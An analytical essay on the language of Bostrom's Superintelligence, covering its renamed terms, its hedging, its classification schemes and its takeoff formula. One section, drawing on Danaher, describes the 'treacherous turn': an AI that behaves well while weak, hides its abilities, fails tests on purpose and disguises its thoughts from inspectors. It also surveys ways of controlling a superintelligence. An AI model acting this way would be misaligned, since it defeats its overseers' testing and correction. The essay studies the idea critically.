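- "Coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky proposed it as a goal for a machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a Singularity Institute paper.
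- "Computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.
- "Cosmic endowment", the matter and energy that humanity's descendants could use if they colonised space.
- "Posthuman", in a passage on the chance of becoming "beatific posthuman spirits".

Bostrom even keeps "friendly" as an ordinary adjective. He warns of "unfriendly superintelligence" in the preface and titles a box in chapter 12 "An AI that wants to be friendly". Later researchers have also kept using the inherited terms. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats "recursive self-improvement", another phrase that Bostrom kept, as standard in the recent literature and cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for it.

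Bostrom mostly dropped the words that an educated outsider might already have heard and kept the ones that only insiders knew, such as "computronium", which has no associations for someone who has never seen it before. He may have been worried about associations, but a concern for precision would have led him to much the same choices. An author can define an unfamiliar word to mean whatever he wants, whereas "singularity" already had eight other meanings.

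The phrase "posthuman spirits" is harder to explain by either motive, because it is vague and openly utopian. In the book's last sentence, Bostrom also looks forward to a "jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". He seems to have objected more to the reputation of techno-utopian writing than to its hopes.

### Others who gave up the word

Some of the people who had used the word "singularity" most were also abandoning it. On his website, Yudkowsky explains that it had a much narrower meaning when his institute was founded and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He tells readers to forget the word and starts again with Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom made the same two complaints on page 2 of Superintelligence, in more elaborate prose.

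Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked for the Singularity Institute, took a similar precaution in their 2012 survey "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They explained that people associated the word "singularity" with several claims they did not intend to defend, so they had to begin by saying what they were not claiming. Disclaimers like this take up space and put the unwanted claims in front of the reader. The survey also appeared in a volume called *Singularity Hypotheses*, so they could not avoid the word entirely.

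In the same volume, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, went further and objected to the word "superintelligence". They cited studies in which ordinary people linked intelligence with good qualities and thought it unlikely to go with dishonesty. Readers might therefore assume that a superintelligent machine would be honest or modest. To prevent that mistake, they wrote "machine superoptimizer" instead, meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. Bostrom kept "superintelligence" and addressed the same mistake by defining "intelligence" narrowly.

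The best evidence of an openly stated motive is the institute's own change of name in January 2013. The immediate reason for the change was that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their brands. According to MIRI (2013), the institute did market research to choose the new name, and researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The staff settled on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointing out that university departments tend to have very general names, and said that the mission had not changed. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion of the news on LessWrong, one reader welcomed a name that would not give newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

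The institute therefore chose its new name partly to please academics, and its staff said so openly. Bostrom knew these people well, and he names Muehlhauser and Salamon in his acknowledgments. He had probably thought about how academics would react to the word "singularity" too, but this is an inference from whom he knew, and he did not mention it on page 2.

### Chalmers and the word he kept

If ambiguity had been the only problem, Bostrom could have defined "singularity", as the well-known philosopher of mind David Chalmers had already done. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Between them he placed a "core" sense, Good's intelligence explosion, and said he would always use the word in that sense.

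Although the paper uses the word "singularity", the rest of it is more conventionally analytic than anything in *Superintelligence*. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has two numbered premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He adds time limits and allows for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. He says he sets the argument out this way so that opponents can see exactly which step they have to deny.

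Academics also responded to Chalmers's *The Singularity* despite the word in its title. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, including one by Bostrom, and the paper's university page lists 427 citations. Chalmers also kept the term "uploading", and an excerpt from the paper came out as *Mind Uploading* in 2014, the same year as Bostrom's book.

Chalmers's example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a philosopher of his standing could probably have used any word he liked. He was also writing for specialists, who are used to stipulated definitions and expect an author to keep to them throughout a long paper. Bostrom also wanted general readers, who were more likely to keep reading the popular meaning into "singularity". Chalmers later moved towards the other vocabulary. In his 2012 reply to the commentators, he defined "a singularity (or an intelligence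 explosion)", treating the two as equivalent. On his website, in *papers on AI and computation*, he describes the original article as about "artificial superintelligence" and the argument for an "intelligence explosion", and "singularity" appears only in titles.

Chalmers thought academics might have neglected the subject because the idea's "highly speculative flavour" put them off. If he was right, a new name could get a sceptic to open the book but would not make its contents less speculative.

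### Does renaming hide where the ideas came from?

A critic could object that the new vocabulary hides the ideas' transhumanist origins. In *Toward Dystopia*, a review of the book in the religious magazine First Things, Gladden Pappin wrote that Bostrom had tried to give transhumanism "a serious academic mien" ever since he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Pappin was describing Bostrom's career, not his choice of terms, but a critic could easily extend the objection to a term like "whole brain emulation", which on this view is just a more respectable name for uploading.

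Bostrom's defenders can reply that claims made in the new terms are narrower, and they are right about three of the four terms in the table. Someone who argues for whole brain emulation, for example, does not have to show that anyone survives it. But this does not answer the objection, because a narrower term can still hide its origins.

The origins of an idea have no bearing on whether it is true, but they matter to a reader who is weighing how many people reached it independently. Bostrom had been talking to the singularitarians since the 1990s. A reader who believed that this Oxford philosopher had reached their conclusions separately would wrongly treat his book as independent confirmation.

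Bostrom did not hide his links to singularity and transhumanist thought. He names Vinge and Kurzweil on page 2, calls Vinge's essay "seminal", and lists nine works by Yudkowsky in the bibliography. Pappin easily identified the movement. But neither the title page nor the publisher's note about the author mentions the World Transhumanist Association. The one survey Bostrom cites against the word "singularity" had by then been reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (Sandberg 2013), though he cites the earlier version.

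The institute's change of name obscured the history a little more. Bostrom's bibliography lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as the publisher of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, though it was then called the Singularity Institute. This probably only reflects a habit of using a publisher's current name, but it removes the word "singularity" from the two entries where it would have been most informative. Chalmers was more direct, stating in a footnote that others had discussed his main themes many times, especially outside universities, and that he hopes to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

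## Hedged and conditional claims

Bostrom chose the strength of his claims as carefully as he chose his terms. Near the end of the preface, on page viii, he writes, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." He adds that he has probably also missed considerations important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He follows this admission with a comparison that makes it much less damaging to his warning about human extinction.

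### The admission and the comparison

Before making the comparison, Bostrom says he has covered the text with an "unsightly smudge" of qualifiers, and he lists eight, running roughly from the weakest, "possibly", to the strongest, "almost certainly". He says he placed each one deliberately, but he thinks these "topical applications of epistemic modesty" are not enough without a "systemic" admission of uncertainty. The pun is on medicine, where a topical treatment is applied to one area and a systemic one treats the whole body. The distinction is fair, because a "probably" can express doubt about the sentence it appears in, but not about a consideration the author has never thought of.

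An author can truthfully say that many of his claims are probably wrong while standing by each one. If a book makes 500 separate claims and its author is 95 per cent sure of each, he should expect about 25 to be false. Philosophers discuss a puzzle of this kind as the paradox of the preface. But Bostrom admits to more than scattered mistakes when he calls the whole book "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading".

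In the same sentence he says that the other views in the literature are "substantially worse", including the "null hypothesis" that people can safely or reasonably ignore superintelligence for the time being. In statistics, the null hypothesis is the assumption of no effect, which researchers keep until the evidence goes against it. A critic who finds an error in chapter 4 has therefore only confirmed Bostrom's admission on page viii, and has to show that some other view is better to damage his argument.

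This is a reasonable standard for a practical question. People have to act on some view of the future, and a view that is slightly wrong about a danger is more useful than one that leaves it out. But Bostrom doesn't argue for the comparison in the preface, and he makes it easier by naming only the weakest rival, complacency. Readers had other views to choose from. Robin Hanson, for example, found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, and disagreed with Bostrom mainly about whether one project could get there alone.

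### Kinds of hedge

Many of the hedges in the body of the book express a probability, as when Bostrom writes on page 65 that a takeoff "will likely be explosive". Some limit the scope of a claim. After describing an AI that makes exactly a million paperclips and then never stops checking them, he explains that he is claiming only that people will find it much easier to believe they have a solution than to find one, not that nobody could prevent this. Elsewhere he describes the limits of what he or anyone knows, as on page 77, where he concedes that it is unclear how hard it would be to improve the software of a machine that had reached human level.

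The remaining hedges attach a condition. On page 74 Bostrom expects the effort going into a promising machine to grow, at least "in the absence of" deliberate measures to stop it. On page 116 he suggests that the first superintelligence may have some random or very simple goal "absent a special effort". Readers learn from these conditions what could change the outcome, which they would not learn from "probably" alone. The conditions also make the forecasts hard to test. If people take the precautions and nothing terrible happens, Bostrom can say the precautions worked, and a critic can say there was never any danger.

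Phrasing a title as a question can also serve as a hedge. One of the fifteen chapter titles is a question, "Is the default outcome doom?", and so are eight of the section headings, including "Will the frontrunner get a decisive strategic advantage?" Early in the doom chapter, Bostrom writes that he and his readers can "begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing catastrophe as a "plausible" default outcome. This is far from asserting that catastrophe is the default, since readers are only beginning to see an outline, the argument is for fear rather than belief, and the outcome is only plausible. Yet at the start of chapter 9 he writes that if catastrophe is the default, "our thinking must immediately turn" to countermeasures.

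In his summary of the argument on page 116, Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit. He concludes that the outcome "could easily" be extinction. "Could easily" is ambiguous, because "could" claims only a possibility and "easily" makes it sound probable.

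In an invented example, a sceptical reader takes the three expressions to mean 20, 30 and 70 per cent, each assuming the previous step has happened, while an alarmed reader takes them to mean 80, 80 and 90 per cent.

- The sceptic's chance for all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 4 per cent.
- The alarmed reader's is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58 per cent.

Both figures assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. If each reader gives that a 50 per cent chance, their overall estimates are about 2 and 29 per cent, and both readings fit the wording. Even a 2 per cent chance of such an outcome would justify a lot of work, so the gap matters less for Bostrom's advice than for working out what he believed.

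### Counting the preface

The preface to *Superintelligence* is short enough to check, word by word, whether Bostrom hedges only where doubt does little harm to his argument. A suspicious reader might expect him to qualify the dates and premises but state the frightening consequences flatly.

A word or phrase counts as a hedge or booster only if it changes how far Bostrom commits himself to a claim. The count excludes the eight qualifiers that he lists as examples, "would" when it only follows from a condition, "could" when it means ability, "might" in an indirect question, words of amount or frequency, and expressions of hope. Conditions, such as those introduced by "if" and "once", are separate from hedges and boosters.

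| What the claim is about | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and its consequences | "could" (become very powerful), "in principle", "looks" (quite difficult), "looks like" (only one chance), "quite possibly", "probably" (the last challenge) | "certainly" (have strong reason) |
| When it will arrive | "no part of the argument", "seems", "somewhat likely", "don't know for sure" | None |
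| How easy the book is to read | "don't think", "could" (prove a narrow demographic), "think", "should" (be accessible) | None |
| How reliable the book is | "probably" (wrong), "likely" (to have missed something), "believe", "likely" (to be seriously wrong), "think" | None |

The total is nineteen hedges and one booster, or four boosters if "always" and two emphatic uses of "do" are also counted. Nearly half of the hedges are about the book rather than machines.

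The hedges are densest in the claims about timing, where two sentences contain four. But six apply to superintelligence and its consequences, including the claim that it is probably the last challenge humanity will face. Bostrom doesn't hedge when he writes about losing control. He says that the fate of the species "would depend" on the machine's actions, that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us" from replacing it, and that "Our fate would be sealed." He hedges the conclusion that people will get only one chance with "looks like," but not the reason he gives for it, which is that the machine would stop them from trying again.

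These unhedged sentences all depend on an earlier "if" or "once", so they are not overclaims. Bostrom also writes without hedging on page 122, where he says that if a superintelligence with one of several badly chosen goals gained a decisive advantage, "it is game over for humanity". But "Our fate would be sealed" is a complete sentence, and anyone who quotes it alone leaves out the condition.

The preface's condition, "If some day we build machine brains", has disappeared by the end of the book, where the clearest remaining doubt is about timing. In the closing pages, reproduced in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. "We have little idea when the detonation will occur," he writes, treating only the date as uncertain. He says some "little idiot" is "bound to" press the button and the chances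 that everyone will put the bomb down "seem" almost negligible, though the explosion "might still be many decades off".

### Studying B without establishing A

Most of the book has the form "if A, then B". Bostrom told Fitch that he wanted to draw attention to what would follow "if AI research were to succeed in its original ambition". On page 62 he points out that someone could expect human-level machines to take a very long time, or have no opinion about the date, and still hold a strong view about how fast progress would be afterwards.

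This structure lets a writer examine B at length without having to establish A. A fire engineer can study how smoke would spread through a hotel without predicting a fire or waiting for one. But when the conditionals form a chain, each chapter inherits the uncertainty of the chapters before it, and by chapter 8 a reader may have forgotten how many assumptions the argument depends on. Bostrom himself occasionally states an assumption as fact. For example, the paragraph on page 62 that separates the two questions begins, "Given that machines will eventually vastly exceed biology in general intelligence".

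A condition can also keep a forecast from being false when the predicted date is far off. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes a sentence about the board game Go under the words "Eighteen months ago". Bostrom wrote that programs were improving by about one dan, or rank, a year, and that if this continued they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, less than two years after the book came out, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Bostrom's sentence wasn't false, because the rate had not continued, but anyone who had relied on it for planning would have been wrong by about eight years.

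In 2014 Hanson complained that Bostrom had assumed his most important condition, a local explosion in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from losing to a single well-equipped human to overpowering everybody. The project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, though the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps outsiders too. A project that kept its discoveries secret would deny them to its rivals, but would also lose the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to somebody in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. In his view, Bostrom mentioned some factors that could make such an explosion more or less likely, but otherwise assumed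 readers would think it likely enough to deserve the analysis.

This is a little unfair to chapter 4, where Bostrom spends about a dozen pages arguing for rapid progress. He suggests that a human-level machine might quickly read everything on the internet, spread to existing hardware, and attract more researchers and money. But these are reasons for one machine to improve quickly, and Hanson was asking why its competitors wouldn't do the same. The chapter's main diagram also leaves out the competitors. It plots the machine's ability against two horizontal lines, one for a single person with current tools and one for humanity as a whole, both fixed at their 2014 levels. A machine that crosses the upper line has therefore surpassed the world of 2014, but it may not have surpassed its contemporaries.

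Bostrom's claim about speed also changes in strength over the chapter. On page 65 he writes that the takeoff "will likely be explosive". In a box on page 77, "the claim is simply" that feedback tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, which could be true even of a takeoff that lasted fifty years. He ends the chapter by saying that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" but that nobody can exclude a slow one, and a "medium" takeoff can take years.

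A later online essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, calls the arguments for a fast takeoff circular. One example it criticises is a machine with two parts, one for specialised tasks and one for general reasoning. The general part improves without any visible effect until it overtakes the specialised part, and then the whole machine suddenly starts improving at the general part's brisk pace. The essay objects that Bostrom simply assumes this pace. He does, but he offers the case only as one in which progress could be very easy. Possible cases are enough to show that a fast takeoff might happen, but not that it is "likely".

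Bostrom's best reply to Hanson is that his argument only requires a fast takeoff to be likely enough to prepare for. On page 64 Bostrom points out that in a slow takeoff people could try out different approaches, and better solutions would make most of their early preparations obsolete. In a fast takeoff they would have only what they had already prepared. Work done in advance therefore matters most in a fast takeoff, even if a slow one is more probable, which is a good reason to write mainly about the fast case.

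He also argues that a single project could win without a fast takeoff. Suppose the process takes a year, with nine months to reach the point where the machine does most of the work of improving itself and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the next, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. The example shows how a modest lead could become decisive, but it assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader, which Hanson disputed. The reply justifies studying the danger, but it gives less support to the words "plausible default outcome", because a risk can be worth insuring against even if it is not the default outcome.

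### A number or a caveat

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about hedging in 2008. In a post titled *Overconfidence is Stylish*, Hanson quoted a description of William Strunk, the original author of *The Elements of Style*, whose rule was "Make definite assertions" and who thought it worse to be irresolute than wrong. Hanson took this as a clear demonstration that people prefer the overconfident. A reader objected that Strunk was only telling writers to work out what they thought and write it down, since nobody can tell whether an idea deserves confidence until its author has stated it.

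Yudkowsky answered in *Say It Loud*, whose title comes from Strunk's advice to say a word loud if you don't know how to pronounce it. He borrowed Goofus and Gallant, the badly behaved and well-behaved boys of an American children's magazine. Goofus says that the sky, if there is such a thing, might or might not have a colour, and that he feels inclined to say it might be green. Gallant says, "70% probability the sky is green." Gallant sounds more confident and is badly mistaken, but he has told his listeners exactly how uncertain he is. Yudkowsky suspected that people often add caveats to avoid admitting to themselves that they were wrong. In a 2015 note he added that he was not telling anyone to sound surer than they were, and only thought it acceptable to write "60% probability" instead of "two paragraphs of timid language".

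Readers learn more from a forecast that gives a number than from one hedged only in words. The sceptical and alarmed readers of page 116 could not have reached 4 and 58 per cent if the author had given three percentages. Readers can multiply numbers along a chain of argument, and with enough forecasts they can check whether events an author called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Bostrom puts no figure on a fast takeoff in chapter 4 or on catastrophe in chapter 8.

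Words can convey probability nearly as well as numbers when an author uses them as a scale. On page 82, Bostrom considers whether two projects would take off at the same time. He calls this "highly unlikely" in a fast takeoff, says a medium takeoff "could easily go either way", and thinks it "highly likely" that several projects would take off together in a slow one. Few readers would mistake the order of these probabilities or misjudge their sizes by much.

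A number alone also leaves out the reasons for doubt. A person who says 50 per cent may have a lot of evidence or none. "50 per cent absent a special effort" is more useful than "50 per cent", because people then know what to work on. Giving the number and the condition together is most informative, but neither Gallant nor Bostrom does this.

Yudkowsky also proposed judging humility by whether people have planned for being wrong, rather than by how they word their claims. Bostrom does fairly well on this test. He devotes all of chapter 11, about 25 pages, to scenarios in which no single project takes control at the start. In chapter 15 he argues that even well-meant interventions might make things worse, so people should prefer work that would help across a wide range of scenarios, and he recommends strategic analysis and capacity-building. He would have had less reason to include either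 discussion if he had been sure his account was right.

### Protection by wording and protection by content

One part of Bostrom's argument is hard to refute for a reason unrelated to its hedges. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared this part to a defence of belief in God.

People who believe in a perfectly good and all-powerful God have to explain suffering. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer dying in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that because its pain does not seem necessary for any greater good, it probably isn't, and such a God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems unnecessary" to "probably is unnecessary" because, they say, human beings understand so little of reality and morality that God may have reasons they cannot grasp.

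Danaher thought that Bostrom rejected a similar inference in chapter 8, that an AI is friendly because it seems friendly in tests. Bostrom's reason is the "treacherous turn", his name for the danger that a hostile machine will cooperate while it is weak and strike once people can no longer resist.

As an invented example, suppose a machine is as likely to be hostile as friendly, and a friendly one passes the test 99 per cent of the time. If a hostile one passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the machine is friendly from 50 to 83 per cent. If a hostile one also passes 99 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

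Bostrom writes without hedging that an unfriendly AI of sufficient intelligence "realizes" that it should behave well at first. When Danaher quotes the sentence, he substitutes "may realise" in square brackets, which makes Bostrom seem more cautious than he was. The change hardly affects the argument, because good behaviour is weak evidence of friendliness with or without the hedge. The hedge matters more in the claim that a takeoff "will likely be explosive", because without "likely", a single slow takeoff would refute it.

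A claim with this second kind of protection can be sound. If honest clerks and careful embezzlers keep equally tidy books, for example, an auditor has good reason to look at something other than the books. But Danaher worried about how far the suspicion would spread. Bostrom allows that a machine might also hide its abilities, fail tests on purpose, and disguise its thoughts from programmers who inspect them. Danaher wrote that, if so, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time.

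Danaher saw two ways to take this. The conclusion may be absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, in which case people should revise the idea of the treacherous turn and carry on with cautious testing. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case he should be more worried than he seems, and people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher did not choose between them. He thought the participants in the debate first had to settle how far-fetched a possibility could be and still count.

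The example of Watson leaves out Bostrom's condition that the machine be intelligent enough to plan a long deception. People had plenty of evidence, from how Watson worked and what it got wrong, that it was not. Danaher's question is much harder to answer for a machine that is that intelligent. Bostrom writes on page 129, without hedging, that such a machine's capacity for strategic planning defeats any method that relies on observing its behaviour.

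## Definitions and classifications

On page 129, straight after ruling out tests of behaviour, Bostrom sorts the remaining ways of controlling a superintelligence into two families. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. He divides each family into four methods and ends the chapter with a table of all eight. He classifies most of his subjects in much the same way.

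| Question | Categories | Basis of the division |
|---|---|---|
| How might superintelligence come about? | Artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, networks and organisations | The technology |
| What form might it take? | Speed, collective, quality | How it surpasses people |
| How long would the takeoff last? | Slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), fast (minutes, hours or days) | Duration |
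| How could people control it? | Capability control, motivation selection | Ability or motive |
| What kind of system should they build? | Oracle (answers questions), genie (carries out one command at a time), sovereign (pursues broad aims on its own), tool (has no goals by design) | How it acts |
| How could success end in catastrophe? | Perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion, mind crime | Where the harm arises |

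Some of these categories are less precise than they look in a table. The division between ability and motive covers nearly everything, since a machine that sets out to do harm must be both able and inclined to do it. But Bostrom classes incentives as capability control, even though a machine that behaves well for a reward can still do everything it could do before. His descriptions of takeoff speeds on pages 63 and 64 leave out a takeoff of three weeks, though he counts weeks as fast on page 78. Little in the argument depends on this gap.

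Bostrom criticizes his division of systems into four kinds more than his other classifications. He points out that a sovereign could imitate a genie, that a genie whose owner only asks it questions is in effect an oracle, and that an oracle could write out the source code for a genie. He concludes that the real difference between oracles, genies and sovereigns is which precautions people can take with them. For example, people can seal an oracle in a box, but not a sovereign. This criticism makes the division more useful, because readers can see what the safety of an oracle would depend on.

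### Sorting the failures

Bostrom's discussion of failure modes, on pages 119 to 126, shows the method step by step. He begins with failure in general, such as a project running out of money or its machine never becoming superintelligent. He calls these failures "benign" and those that involve existential catastrophe "malignant". Doctors use the same terms for tumours, and here the terms treat human extinction and lost funding as two kinds of failure. He then notes that the number of malignant failures will be either zero or one, and that only a project that has got a great deal right can have one. Both remarks are sensible, and a reader can take them in without feeling much.

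Bostrom coins "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. (To instantiate something general is to provide a particular case of it.) He illustrates the term with five pairs of lines, each a goal followed by its perverse instantiation. The second goal repeats the first, "Make us smile", and adds a clause to rule out the first perverse instantiation, but the machine satisfies the new goal perversely too.

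Bostrom uses "infrastructure profusion" to describe a machine turning much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, even if the goal itself is harmless. He returns to the paperclip machine to distinguish this from perverse instantiation. The surplus paperclips are a perverse instantiation, and the factories are infrastructure profusion. A reader who follows this distinction is thinking about how to classify the factories instead of whether anyone would build such a machine.

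Unlike infrastructure profusion, "mind crime" involves harm inside the machine, where the victims are conscious simulations. The label is much less neutral than "infrastructure profusion" or "perverse instantiation". It also fits poorly under "malignant", which Bostrom had reserved for existential catastrophes, because a machine could mistreat simulated minds and still leave humanity with a good future.

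Chapter 8 has less than two pages on whether catastrophe is the default outcome and about seven on the kinds of catastrophe. This imbalance is partly justified, because each plausible goal that goes wrong is some evidence that goals are hard to specify, and so bears on how likely catastrophe is. Engineers had also already seen mild cases, which makes the classification useful even to a reader who doubts the hypothetical ones. In a box in chapter 10, Bostrom describes an automated search for a circuit that would generate an oscillating signal, in which the researchers withheld a component that seemed indispensable. The search produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

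### What a list or a name adds

A sorted list looks complete. Bostrom guards against this by ending his list of failure modes with "This inventory is incomplete", although a missing danger would only have strengthened his case. A long list can also impress readers more than it should. In chapter 2 he says that having several paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each of the five paths had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five depended on the same breakthrough, it would still be 20 per cent. Bostrom also considers brain–computer interfaces an unlikely source of superintelligence, and thinks biology and better organisations would produce only weak forms of it. That leaves two strong candidates, AI and brain emulation, which share some neuroscience.

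Eliminating the items on a list looks like proof, and it is proof if the list covers every possibility. On pages 124 and 125 Bostrom considers machines that aim for a result that is merely good enough, and says there are "at least two" ways to build one:

- **Widen the target**, say to anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. This fails, he argues, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has hit the target, so it always has some reason to go on checking.
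- **Accept the first plan** that has a 95 per cent chance of success. His objection is that the first plan to occur to the machine might be the one that uses up the galaxy.

The second objection is weaker than the first because it shows only that the design comes with no guarantee, not that it would fail. Bostrom acknowledges that better designs may exist, but a reader who has just seen two proposals fail in two paragraphs may well conclude that the whole approach is hopeless.

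In chapter 10, Bostrom leaves open whether an oracle or a sovereign is the better choice, because an oracle is easier to confine while a sovereign gives its operator less power to misuse. He suspects that the safety of tools is an illusion, and he thinks genies have many of the disadvantages of both oracles and sovereigns.

Finally, names make ideas easy to cite. Brundage praised the book for its "principles, terms, and typologies", and even opponents adopted them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that Bostrom often leaves his conclusion implicit, and so rebuilds the argument as explicit premises. The second premise uses Bostrom's own term, stating that some superintelligent agent will probably acquire a "decisive strategic advantage". Such a name is useful when it stands for a definition, because both sides can then check whether a case fits, but it does harm when people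 cite it in place of an argument. For example, the warning that a project "risks infrastructure profusion" sounds like a diagnosis but gives no reason to expect infrastructure profusion.

### Statements set apart from the text

Bostrom prints some of his definitions and principles under their own headings, as a mathematics textbook does with theorems. One, on page 100, is the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", which readers in the online discussion *Superintelligence 8* shortened to "WSST". A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold "if and only if" a patient system, alert to existential risks and facing no opponents, could use it to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Logicians use "if and only if" to mark an exact definition, but this one relies on the vague terms "patient" and "a large part".

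Three pages after the definition, Bostrom says that the threshold appears to be quite low. He thinks humanity passed it long ago, perhaps twenty thousand years ago with stone axes and fire, though he admits that there is "something queer" about saying so when no singleton could have formed then. His reason is that natural risks are small over the relevant timescales, so a patient and united species could safely go slowly. The claim depends on this reason because the formal definition contains no facts about the world.

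The "technological completion conjecture", on page 229, has the same format but a different function. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom concedes this, for the sake of argument, to scientists who say that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do the work. He answers that effort might cease, and that even if every technology arrives eventually, it still matters when each one arrives, who has it and what the circumstances are. Quoted alone, the conjecture might be mistaken for his own argument that superintelligence is inevitable.

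The next page uses the same format for a recommendation, the "principle of differential technological development", which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but complained that the book offers little guidance on which technologies to choose or how to change their pace.

### The takeoff formula

The most formal-looking statement in the main text is on page 65:

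Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" for the effort that goes into improving the machine and "recalcitrance" for the difficulty of improving it. In his model, the machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.

In an invented example, a machine with 100 units of intelligence devotes all of it to improving itself, so its effort is also 100. If its recalcitrance is 10, it gains 10 units in the first month. Later gains depend on how its recalcitrance changes as it improves. The table shows the gain recalculated each month.

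| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Gain in the first month | Intelligence after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 10 | about 1,970 |
| Stays the same | 10 | about 314 |
| Doubles | 10 | 220 |
| Quadruples | 10 | about 186 |

An observer who had watched only the first month could not tell these four machines apart. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used algebra to rule out an intelligence explosion when recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. He also wrongly said that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says on page 66 that people often make the easiest improvements first, and he compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at the edges, harder in the middle and easy again near the end.

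Benthall also complained that the formula has no units, which is a more serious problem. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms. He suggests that one could calculate a system's recalcitrance from the improvement that a given effort produces. No observation could then refute the formula, because it would amount to a definition of recalcitrance.

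Bostrom's equation for the speed of an intelligence explosion is useful because it separates how hard people and machines will work on the problem (optimization power) from how hard the problem is (recalcitrance), which lets critics specify which part they dispute. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of chapter 4, one reader disputed Bostrom's account of recalcitrance. The reader thought that developers would probably have already used up the spare hardware and unread text Bostrom was counting on, and that each would give only a one-off gain anyway. On this view, the case for a fast takeoff had to rest on a huge increase in effort.

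Benthall narrowed the question to prediction, because planning well requires predicting well. He listed four ways a machine could predict better: calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions, or get better data. Accuracy cannot exceed perfection, and hardware limits speed. A machine cannot improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, and it has to get data from the outside world. He concluded that a machine could not cause an intelligence explosion merely by rewriting its own software. But these limits show only that improvement must stop somewhere, and he didn't estimate how far above human ability that point is. Bostrom's machine also acquires hardware and data.

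The formula cannot support a forecast of speed, because nobody had measured the effort or the recalcitrance for a machine that did not exist. The claim that a takeoff "will likely be explosive" therefore rests on Bostrom's informal reasons for expecting effort to rise and recalcitrance to stay low.

### Categories before measurements

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. When the power of a sound grows exponentially, its level in decibels grows linearly. In chapter 4 Bostrom writes of a machine whose capacity doubles every 18 months, but in chapter 6 he explains why no familiar measure of intelligence would suit such a machine. He says that if people learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, they would have no idea what it could do. He instead lists six important tasks, including hacking, strategy and technological research, and says that a system that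 sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence. This is slightly unfair, because page 107 describes it in terms of prediction and planning, but that description is too loose to measure anything. Lawrence drew a comparison with machine tools. People long ago built tools that could make other tools more precisely than any human hand, which is a kind of self-improvement. Engineers can say how far this process has gone and discuss its physical limits because they define precision by the tolerances of the finished part. Without an equivalent definition of intelligence, Lawrence thought, Bostrom could combine whichever facets of it made for the worst case. Lawrence also doubted that a machine could surpass people in every respect at once, since improving one ability might make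 another worse.

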